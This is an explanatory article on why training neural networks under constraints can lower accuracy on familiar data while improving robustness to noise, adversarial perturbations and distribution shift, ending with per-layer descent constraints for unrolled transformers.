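# The trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and out-of-distribution robustness in neural networks trained with and without constraints

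## What is traded, and how is it measured?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label. To train one, a developer collects example inputs with their correct outputs, picks a loss (a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct one) and adjusts the weights until the average loss over the examples is low. Networks trained this way usually do well on new inputs of the same kind. They often do much worse on inputs that differ from the examples, such as grainier pictures, images from another hospital's scanner or text in a new genre. Developers can add requirements to the training that make such failures rarer, but these sometimes make the network slightly worse on familiar inputs. Researchers call this the trade-off between in-distribution accuracy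 and out-of-distribution robustness.

### Familiar and shifted inputs

A distribution describes a source of data: which inputs turn up, how often, and with which correct outputs. Call the training distribution $P$ and the one that the network meets in use $Q$. Test inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from $P$ and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different distribution. A network's risk is its expected loss over a distribution, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, splits the risk in use into two parts:

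$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\Delta$ is the increase in risk from $P$ to $Q$. The equation holds for any network because it defines $\Delta$. A change to the training reduces risk on $Q$ when it lowers $\Delta$ by more than it raises $R_P$. No method can guarantee a small $\Delta$ for every possible $Q$, so any guarantee has to assume some relation between the two distributions.

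Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give one common description of that relation in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing networks under realistic shifts. They treat $P$ and $Q$ as different mixtures of domains, where a domain might be one hospital, one camera trap or one user. The test domains may be entirely new, as when a tumour detector is trained on slides from a few hospitals and then used at another, or they may be the training domains in new proportions. In the second case, the concern is accuracy on a group that made up only a small part of the training data.

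Noise experiments separate ID from OOD data by the strength of the noise. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) add random noise with standard deviation $\gamma\sigma_x$, where $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the clean data. They train at one level, $\gamma_{\text{train}}$, and count every test level up to $\gamma_{\text{train}}$ as ID and every higher level as OOD. This convention is slightly loose, since it counts clean inputs as ID even for a network trained only on noisy ones.

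For large language models, it is harder to tell which inputs are OOD because the models were trained on so much text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in a toy setting by training a character-level model from scratch on short stories that GPT-4 wrote. These stories should contain no typos, so a story with typos can safely be considered OOD. Large language models are also trained in several stages, as *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so it is unclear which stage's data should count as $P$.

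### Average loss, penalties and constraints

A developer has only $N$ examples from $P$. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the weights $\theta$ solely to minimise the average loss on those examples, $\hat R(\theta)$. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between this average and the true risk on $P$. This gap is separate from $\Delta$. More examples from $P$ tend to close the generalisation gap, but they do not necessarily help with a shift to $Q$.

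Suppose the developer also cares about some other quantity $g(\theta)$, for instance how much the output moves when the input moves a little. A regulariser adds it to the loss with a fixed weight $w$, so that training minimises $\hat R(\theta) + w\,g(\theta)$. A constraint instead sets a limit $b$: minimise $\hat R(\theta)$ subject to $g(\theta) \le b$. A standard way to train under the constraint uses the Lagrangian,

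$$\hat R(\theta) + \lambda\,[\,g(\theta) - b\,],$$

in which the multiplier $\lambda$ (also known as the dual variable) starts at some value, usually zero, and changes as training goes on. After each step the algorithm replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda + \eta\,[g(\theta) - b]$, or with zero if that comes out negative. Take $b = 0.5$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. While $g$ stands at 0.8 the multiplier rises by 0.03 a step, and the pressure on $g$ grows. Once $g$ has dropped to 0.4 the multiplier falls by 0.01 a step, and training can attend to the ordinary loss again. Set $\eta$ to zero and $\lambda$ never moves, which gives back the regulariser with $w = \lambda$. So the two methods share a formula and differ in what the developer fixes: the weight in one case, the limit in the other. In regularised training someone has to find the weight by trial and error, as Chamon, Paternain and colleagues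 (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, point out, whereas constrained training optimises it along with the network.

For convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), some fixed weight gives the same answer as the constraint, but neural networks are rarely convex, and without convexity there may be no such weight. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example, in which the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the objective is about 0.87. The penalty version minimises $\cos x + w\sin x$ instead. That curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at an end of the interval. For $w$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and breaks the limit. For $w$ above 1 it is at 0, where the limit is met but the objective is 1, higher than the 0.87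 achievable within the limit. No weight gives $\pi/6$. The multiplier method does reach it, though in this example only with a damped version of the update.

This does not make constraints better in general. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit the problem better when the developer has a mild preference and no particular limit in mind. They also grant that a network can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data, which matters a good deal when the new data come from $Q$. The main example of a constraint below is the descent constraint of Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues, which requires every layer of a transformer (the design behind current language models) to lower the average loss by a set factor relative to the layer before.

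### Random noise, adversarial perturbation, natural shift

The meaning of "robust" depends on how the input changed. Random noise is chosen without regard to the network, for example by adding an independent random number to every pixel or to every number that encodes a word. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to cause a particular network to make an error. In a natural shift, the inputs are unedited but come from a new setting, such as a different hospital, camera or genre of text. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use "natural shift" only for test sets of unmodified images and call both noise and attacks "synthetic".

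The difference shows up in what one computes. For random noise $v$, the quantity of interest is the average loss over draws, $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x+v),y)]$, where $y$ is the correct output for $x$. For attacks it is the average of the worst loss within some distance $\varepsilon$ of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+r),y)\Big]$$

A few hundred or a few thousand random draws estimate the noise average well. The maximum is much harder to estimate, because failing to find a damaging $r$ does not prove that none exists. Random testing reveals little about this worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

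A network can withstand random noise but misclassify an input after a much smaller adversarial change, and the reason is geometric. If an input in $d$ dimensions lies at distance $\rho$ from the boundary where the network's label changes, an attacker can reach the boundary with a step of length $\rho$ straight towards it. A random direction is nearly at right angles to that path. Only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length points towards the boundary, so random noise has to be about $\sqrt d$ times longer to change the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this up to constants for flat boundaries and extends it to boundaries that curve only gently. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 dimensions, the factor is about 388. The paper also covers attacks restricted to a random subspace. If the subspace contains 1% of the dimensions,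 the necessary change is only about ten times the worst-case one.

A network trained on noise can therefore classify almost every noisy copy of an image correctly while the decision boundary lies very close in one direction that random draws almost never take. Likewise, protection against every change up to length $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee protection against noise that is typically many times longer, where noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per dimension has typical length $\sigma\sqrt d$. It may help against such noise, but this has to be tested.

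Natural shifts are hard to describe as small changes to individual inputs. A slide from another laboratory is a different image rather than a slightly altered copy, so there is no radius within which to protect the network, and the cues that predicted the label in one hospital may not predict it in another. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify which change the experimenters tested.

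### Accuracy, RMSE and the robustness curve

For tasks with a right answer, the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the network gets right. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without any added perturbation. For reconstruction, where the network must recover a signal such as a video frame from a noisy copy, the usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the reconstructed and true values. A lower RMSE is better. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so one error of size 2 and three perfect values give the same RMSE as four errors of size 1.

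Robustness has no single agreed score. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both accuracy on OOD data and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, and these can rank models differently. Taori and colleagues imagine one classifier that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses 5 points to the shift, while the second loses 14. But the second would be the better one to use, since it is more accurate on both tests. Because the two accuracies tend to rise together across many models, Taori and colleagues also measure robustness relative to what a model's standard accuracy predicts. A cleaner way to judge a constraint is to train the same network with and without it, and report the changes in ID and OOD accuracy separately.

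Even those two numbers depend on how strong a shift the tester picked. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the error against perturbation size instead of reporting it at one size. Their robustness curve concerns worst-case perturbations, but the same plot works for random noise, with accuracy or RMSE on the vertical axis. Worst-case error cannot fall as the permitted perturbation grows, because every smaller attack stays available, but error under random noise can. For example, a network trained on noisy inputs may do better at moderate noise than on clean inputs.

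Two models' curves can cross, and the crossing point is the test perturbation size at which their ranking reverses. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give a toy example with two classifiers that both separate the clean data perfectly. At perturbation size $\varepsilon$, the first has an error of 0% and the second 50%. At $2\varepsilon$, the first has an error of 100%, while the second is still at 50%. A tester who reports only one of these sizes can make either classifier look far better.

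Averaging over all the sizes does not solve the problem. Here are two invented accuracy curves for one network, trained at noise level 0.2 with and without a constraint:

| Test noise level | Ordinary training | With constraint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 90 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 85 | +1 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 77 | +5 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| 1.0 | 51 | 58 | +7 |
| Average | 75 | 78 | +3 |

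Constrained training has the higher average accuracy by 3 points, but the average doesn't show that it is less accurate at both ID levels. The accuracy curves cross at a noise level of about 0.3. The average also depends on the highest noise level tested. Over the levels 0, 0.2 and 0.4 alone, ordinary training leads by 89 to 88.3. A plain average also treats every tested noise level as equally common in use, which is seldom a realistic assumption.

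Averaging over examples can also mislead. Some defences give each input a certified radius, a distance within which the predicted label is proven not to change. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods have raised the average radius while making networks less robust on hard examples, because large gains on easy inputs are enough to raise the average.

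### The break-even share

Whether a trade is worth making depends on how often shifted inputs arrive. Let $s$ be their share of all inputs, $c$ the accuracy that the constraint costs on familiar inputs and $a$ the accuracy that it adds on shifted ones. Overall accuracy rises when $s\,a > (1-s)\,c$, that is, when

$$s > \frac{c}{c+a}$$

If a constraint lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on familiar inputs and raises it by 10 points on shifted ones, it improves overall accuracy when more than 0.3/10.3, or about 2.9%, of inputs are shifted. If it raises accuracy on shifted inputs by only 1 point, that threshold is 23%. In the invented table, if the familiar inputs are clean and the shifted ones all have noise level 1.0, the constraint lowers accuracy by 2 points on the former and raises it by 7 on the latter, so the threshold is 22%. If the shifted inputs have noise level 0.4, the threshold is 67%.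 At noise levels below the crossing point, the constraint doesn't improve accuracy on shifted inputs, so it can't improve overall accuracy whatever their share. For reconstruction, the same calculation needs mean squared errors, because the RMSE of a mixed batch is not the average of the RMSEs of its parts.

The formula gives every error equal weight. If a mistake on a shifted input does $k$ times as much harm as one on a familiar input, $a$ becomes $ka$, and with $k = 10$ the 2.9% drops to about 0.3%. Carlini and colleagues argue, conversely, that when an attack is very unlikely and an error under attack does little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. The formula is also harder to apply to attacks because the attacker controls $s$ and can send only perturbed inputs once doing so is worth the effort.

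## Why would a constraint hurt on familiar data and help elsewhere?

A constraint removes some networks from consideration. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all networks that a given design can produce and $\mathcal F_c$ the subset that meets the constraint. Every network in $\mathcal F_c$ also belongs to $\mathcal F$, so

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F_c} R_P(f)\;\ge\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F} R_P(f).$$

The best constrained network cannot have a lower true risk on the training distribution $P$ than the best network overall. If the best network overall meets the constraint, the two risks are equal and the constraint need not lower ID accuracy. Otherwise, it usually lowers ID accuracy somewhat.

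The inequality compares the best network in each set, but training uses only $N$ examples and rarely finds the best one. It also applies only to $P$, so it doesn't establish which network does better on a shifted distribution $Q$.

### Limited data can reverse the ranking

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a 2026 paper on the case for preferring simple models, splits the true risk of a trained model into two errors. The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the permitted set, and the estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than that best one. A constraint cannot lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents of the training sample. Suppose the best unconstrained network has an error of 3% but training ends at 10%, while the best constrained network has an error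 of 4% and training ends at 8%. The constraint raises the approximation error by 1 point but lowers the estimation error by 3, so ID accuracy improves by 2 points.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to withstand adversarial perturbations. With few training images, this raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added images, and eventually ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy.

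### The constraint has to suit the shift

A constraint helps on $Q$ if it excludes networks that rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label on $P$ but not on $Q$. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) states this as a condition on regularisers. A regulariser can improve OOD accuracy when it penalises shortcuts more heavily than the part of the network that carries over to $Q$.

The developer therefore needs to know something about the shift. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) studied constraints that make a network's internal representation of an image independent of an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour of a digit. Such a constraint can require independence across all images or only among images with the same label. If the label influences the colour, independence within each label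 is correct, because a representation that is useful for predicting the label will be related to colour across the whole dataset. If colour and label have a common cause, independence across all images is correct and independence within each label is wrong. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single fixed constraint of this kind is valid for every shift.

Their experiments show how much the choice of constraint can matter. When the relation between colour and label changed between training and testing, ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy. A standard constraint, which makes the average representation the same in every training domain, reached 29.7%, and a constraint they derived from how the data arose reached 70.4%. When the rotation of the digits changed instead, every method scored between 61% and 63%.

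The best strength for a constraint can also differ between $P$ and $Q$. Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove that the best penalty under a shift can be negative, which rewards large weights, even in settings where a negative penalty would never be best on familiar data. But in the models studied in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), the best penalties for the training and shifted distributions were close once the model had many more parameters than it needed to fit the data.

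*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives an OOD accuracy guarantee for classifiers that use only $k$ input features. Under its conditions, if some such classifier makes no errors on either the training or the shifted distribution, then with enough data, any $k$-feature classifier that best fits the training examples will also have low error on the shifted distribution.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

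Tsipras and colleagues built a small model in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each an independent normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$.

If $d = 10{,}000$, then $\eta = 0.03$, and the sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.87% of the time.

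Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. Shifting each weak feature by that amount against the label changes its mean from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$. The average of the weak features is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.13%. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

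A requirement to ignore the weak features thus costs 4.87 points of clean accuracy and gains 94.87 points under attack. By the break-even formula given earlier, it raises overall accuracy once about 4.9% of inputs are attacked. Under other shifts, the same requirement is useless or harmful, as a calculation in the same model shows:

| Test inputs | Average of weak features | Strong feature only |
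|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.87% | 95% |
| Each feature moved by 0.06 against the label | 0.13% | 95% |
| Random noise of standard deviation 0.06 on each feature | 99.86% | 95% |
| Strong feature matches the label only half the time | 99.87% | 50% |

Random noise largely cancels in the average, so the constraint has little to protect against. In the last row, the strong feature has become the shortcut.

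One might hope for a cleverer classifier that combines both kinds of feature and does well on clean and attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none exists in this model. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an adversary who can change every feature by $2\eta$ or more. With $p = 0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$:

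| Clean accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The factor of 19 comes from how often the two kinds of feature disagree. On clean data the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones 5% of the time, and in those cases the weak ones are the better guide. After the attack they disagree 95% of the time, and in those cases the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell an attacked input from a clean one with the opposite label, because their weak features look exactly alike. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs where the features agree, and $b$ its accuracy on clean inputs where they disagree. Its clean error is $\delta = 0.95(1-a) + 0.05(1-b)$. An answer that is right for a clean input is wrong for the attacked input that looks like it, and vice versa, so accuracy under attack is $0.95(1-b)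 + 0.05(1-a)$, which is never more than $19\delta$.

The proof covers every classifier, however large, and more data would not remove the trade-off. It requires that the strong feature is sometimes wrong ($p<1$) and that the attack is large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that standard image datasets do not meet those assumptions. They measured the distance between images from different classes, where distance means the largest change in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Except for a few duplicated or very noisy images, the gaps were much larger than the usual attacks:

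| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest gap between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to attacks of size less than $r$. Such an attack leaves an image within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the prediction doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic and results from current training methods. In the Tsipras model, by contrast, the classes overlap, because normal distributions extend over all values and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

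The measured gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from the Tsipras model would show large gaps too. Two random points with 10,000 features almost always differ a lot in at least one feature. Among 50,000 examples drawn from that model, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the attack size of 0.06. The nearest-class rule would look perfect on those examples, yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and that the gaps imply a perfect classifier for the whole distribution only if the samples represent it well.

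Yang and colleagues also trained networks directly on the test images, as a proof of concept, and reached at least 99.9% accuracy under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. So a network of ordinary size can represent a robust rule for these images, but this does not show that training on other images will find one. When they trained on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, a network trained against attacks classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of the clean test images, while an ordinarily trained network reached 93.81% on the test images. The constraint hardly reduced the fit to the training data, and most of the drop in accuracy appeared on new images.

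Even when classes are well separated, robust classification may also require an impractically large network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) constructs data that a linear classifier can label perfectly but no network of practical size can label robustly. The points lie on a grid, with one extra coordinate slightly above or below one half depending on the label. An ordinary classifier needs only that coordinate. A small attack erases the difference, so a robust classifier has to store the label of each grid point separately, because the labels follow no pattern. With five positions along each of nine grid directions, it has to store about two million labels, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

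This is a worst case, and photographs are not arbitrary grids of pixels. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside the space of all images, the required network size is exponential in the surface's dimension instead. Earlier work they cite compressed the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to about ten numbers. Still, their result shows that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't imply that a network of reasonable size can be one.

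### A correct constraint can still mislead

Suppose now that the permitted set contains a model that is both accurate and robust. The constraint then adds no error in the inequality, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that the constraint can still raise the clean error when data are limited.

Their example is a linear model with three weights, whose true values can be taken as $(1, 0, 1)$. The only training input is $(0,0,1)$, which determines the third weight but not the other two. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to zero and learns $(0,0,1)$. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$, with its correct output of 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, as the true ones do. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a half each, so training now learns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$.

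The extra example has halved the error in the first weight, from 1 to ½, but has introduced an error of ½ in the second weight, which was correct before. The net effect depends on how much the inputs vary along each direction. If the first two features have zero means and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and are uncorrelated with the others, the mean squared error on clean inputs changes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$. With both variances equal to 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, it rises from 1 to 2.75. The added information was true in both cases. The harm in the second case came from the preference for small weights, which led to a poor solution among those that fit the data.

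In this account, more data should reduce the drop in accuracy, because examples that span all the directions leave nothing to fill in. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy from training against attacks on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same pattern for curves fitted to a staircase-shaped function. Tsipras and colleagues instead saw the drop appear as data increased. Both findings can hold if the drop first grows and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent work in which Min and others prove such a pattern for weak attacks. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, Min and others found that the trade-off remains even with unlimited data.

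The explanation also suggests a remedy that needs no more labels, called robust self-training. A developer first trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a second model to be robust on both sets. The ordinary model's predictions constrain the second model in directions that the labelled data don't determine. For linear regression without noise in the outputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never raises the clean error above that of the ordinary model, given unlimited unlabelled inputs. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images in this way raised the clean accuracy of a network trained against attacks from 87.3% to 91.8%. Ordinary training scored 95.2%, or 96.4% when it used the same unlabelled images. The gap between ordinary and robust training was therefore 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and 4.6 with them. Limited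 data thus seems to explain a good part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, though this experiment can't show whether more data would remove the rest.

### What unlimited data leaves

Two papers from October 2026 narrow the dispute about that remainder. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider two classes and allow any classifier, so network size is not a limit. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with the classifier that has the lowest error under attacks of size $\varepsilon$. If the class densities are well behaved and the Bayes boundary is smooth, the robust boundary lies within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of it. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The two labels are almost equally likely near the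 Bayes boundary, so moving the boundary slightly reduces accuracy only a little.

Their guarantee for finite samples requires about $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof does not cover the sample sizes people train on.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that robustness can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data. It studies two classes with normally distributed features. Let $\mu$ hold the features' means for one class (the other class has $-\mu$), and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary. The most accurate classifier on clean data is linear with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on features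 that vary little. The most robust classifier has weights $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ grows with the strength of the attack. Adding $\tau$ reduces the reliance on features with low variance and small means, which an attacker can easily overwhelm. If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the two classifiers make identical predictions, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. It does when the variances differ among features that carry information about the label.

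Here is an example with two uncorrelated features. One has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, so it is the more reliable guide on clean inputs but easier to push across zero. Attack size is the straight-line distance that the adversary may move the input. Kumano's formulas give:

| Attack size | Most accurate classifier: clean | Same, attacked | Most robust classifier: clean | Same, attacked |
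|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 99.92% | 95.9% | 99.89% | 96.4% |
| 0.58 | 99.92% | 0.9% | 88.0% | 69.2% |

Training for robustness to the small attack lowers accuracy on familiar data by 0.03 points and raises accuracy under attack by about half a point. For the large attack, which can move the second feature by almost twice its mean, the same changes are a 12-point loss and a 68-point gain. The results of Tsipras and Yang also fit this pattern. The intrinsic trade-off is severe only when the attack is large compared with the features that accuracy depends on, and there is none when wide gaps separate the classes.

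Nobody has measured how much of the accuracy on real photographs depends on features that small. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, found that the accuracy gap is smaller for the newest robust models than for early robust models. The gap is still large, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

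## How is a network trained to lower its loss at every layer?

Ordinary training computes the loss only from a network's final output, so the earlier layers can do anything that leads to a good output. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues use the descent constraint to limit what those layers can do, because they expect a network that approaches its answer gradually to be more robust to noisy inputs.

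### Layers as steps of an optimiser

Training a network to lower its loss at every layer builds on unrolling, which means building a neural network whose layers copy the steps of an optimisation algorithm. Gregor and LeCun introduced unrolling in 2010 for sparse coding, where the task is to write a signal $x$ as a combination $Dy$ of the columns of a matrix $D$, using as few columns as possible. The classical algorithm repeatedly moves $y$ a little in the direction that reduces the error $x - Dy$, then shrinks every entry of $y$ towards zero. Each update is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, like a layer of a neural network, so ten updates make a ten-layer network. Training can then choose the matrices, and the network needs far fewer steps than the classical algorithm.

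However, learned steps are not guaranteed to make progress. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, 2023) shows this with a small least-squares problem. The unrolled network's estimate moved in different directions from layer to layer and jumped close to the solution only in the last one or two layers. With noise added at the third step, gradient descent still reached the solution, but the network's estimate ended further from it than it had started. A network trained to make progress at every layer recovered from the same noise.

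Several earlier papers showed that a transformer layer with suitable weights performs a descent step on some energy function. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues instead take an existing architecture and require its layers to lower the training loss, so their method also works on pretrained models.

The analogy with gradient descent is weaker in this setting. Every layer of the sparse coding network receives $x$ again and can use it to correct earlier errors, but only the first layer of a standard transformer receives the input. Also, if the noise is in $x$ itself, gradient descent converges to the solution for the noisy $x$. Hadou and colleagues allowed for this in their sparse coding tests by recomputing the correct answer for each noisy input, but a text classifier has to recover the label of the original text.

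### The constraint and its cap

Computing a loss at every layer requires a prediction at every layer. For classification, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues get each prediction from a readout, which is a single linear layer followed by a function that turns scores into probabilities. All layers share this readout, so they have to represent the label in a way that one linear map can decode. For video denoising, they use each layer's output directly as a reconstruction.

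Let $f_l$ be the loss of layer $l$'s prediction on one input and $F_l = \mathbb{E}[f_l]$ its average over the training distribution. For a network with $L$ layers, the training problem is to minimise $F_L$ subject to

$$F_l \le (1-\alpha)\,F_{l-1}\quad\text{for every layer } l,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each layer must remove at least 20% of the average loss that the previous layer left.

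The constraint limits only the ratio of each layer's average loss to the previous layer's, so a network could meet it by making its first layer's predictions very bad and then improving on them. To prevent this, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues choose a fixed reference value $f_0$ and require the first layer's average loss, $F_1$, to satisfy $F_1 \le (1-\alpha)f_0$. Layer $l$'s average loss can then be at most $(1-\alpha)^l f_0$. In one of their video models, training satisfied the constraints trivially by giving one term of the layer's update zero weight, so they fixed the weights of those terms by hand.

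Because the constraint applies to averages, the loss on a single input may still rise from one layer to the next. In a test with $\alpha = 0.2$ on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, the loss on individual test examples fell in 70.8% of the steps between layers. The ratio of one layer's loss to the previous layer's had a median of 0.82 and a mean of 0.87, against a target of 0.8.

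### One multiplier per layer

Each constraint gets its own multiplier $\lambda_l$, and the Lagrangian is

$$F_L + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\big[F_l-(1-\alpha)F_{l-1}\big],\qquad F_0=f_0.$$

Training alternates between the network's weights and the multipliers, an approach called primal-dual training. For each batch of examples, the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs the batch through the network and computes the average loss after every layer.
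2. It changes the network's weights slightly to lower the Lagrangian, with the multipliers held fixed.
3. It adds $\eta$ times the violation $F_l-(1-\alpha)F_{l-1}$ to each multiplier, stopping at zero.

Here is one such step for an invented three-layer network, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $f_0 = 0.70$ and $\eta = 0.1$:

| Layer | Loss | Limit | Violation | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
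| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | +0.04 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 | +0.07 | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.050 | 0.026 |

The third layer's loss is far below its limit, so its multiplier falls. The second layer doesn't lower the loss enough, so its multiplier rises.

In the experiments the multipliers start at zero, so the first step is identical to ordinary training. For video, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues left the constraints off for a full pass through the data because this made training more stable. They describe the method's overhead as negligible, since it adds one number per layer and reuses outputs the network has already computed. This is plausible for a classifier with two or three labels. But a language model's readout scores every token in the vocabulary, so applying it after each of 32 layers instead of once adds considerable computation.

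### A weighted sum of the layers' losses

Each loss $F_l$ before the last appears twice in the Lagrangian, once in its own constraint and once in the next layer's. Collecting the terms gives

$$(1+\lambda_L)\,F_L+\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\big[\lambda_l-(1-\alpha)\lambda_{l+1}\big]F_l-(1-\alpha)\lambda_1 f_0 .$$

The last term does not depend on the network's weights, so at every step the algorithm minimises a weighted sum of the losses at all layers. It adjusts the weights of that sum as training goes on. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a related method in a similar way, where the multipliers determine how much each layer contributes.

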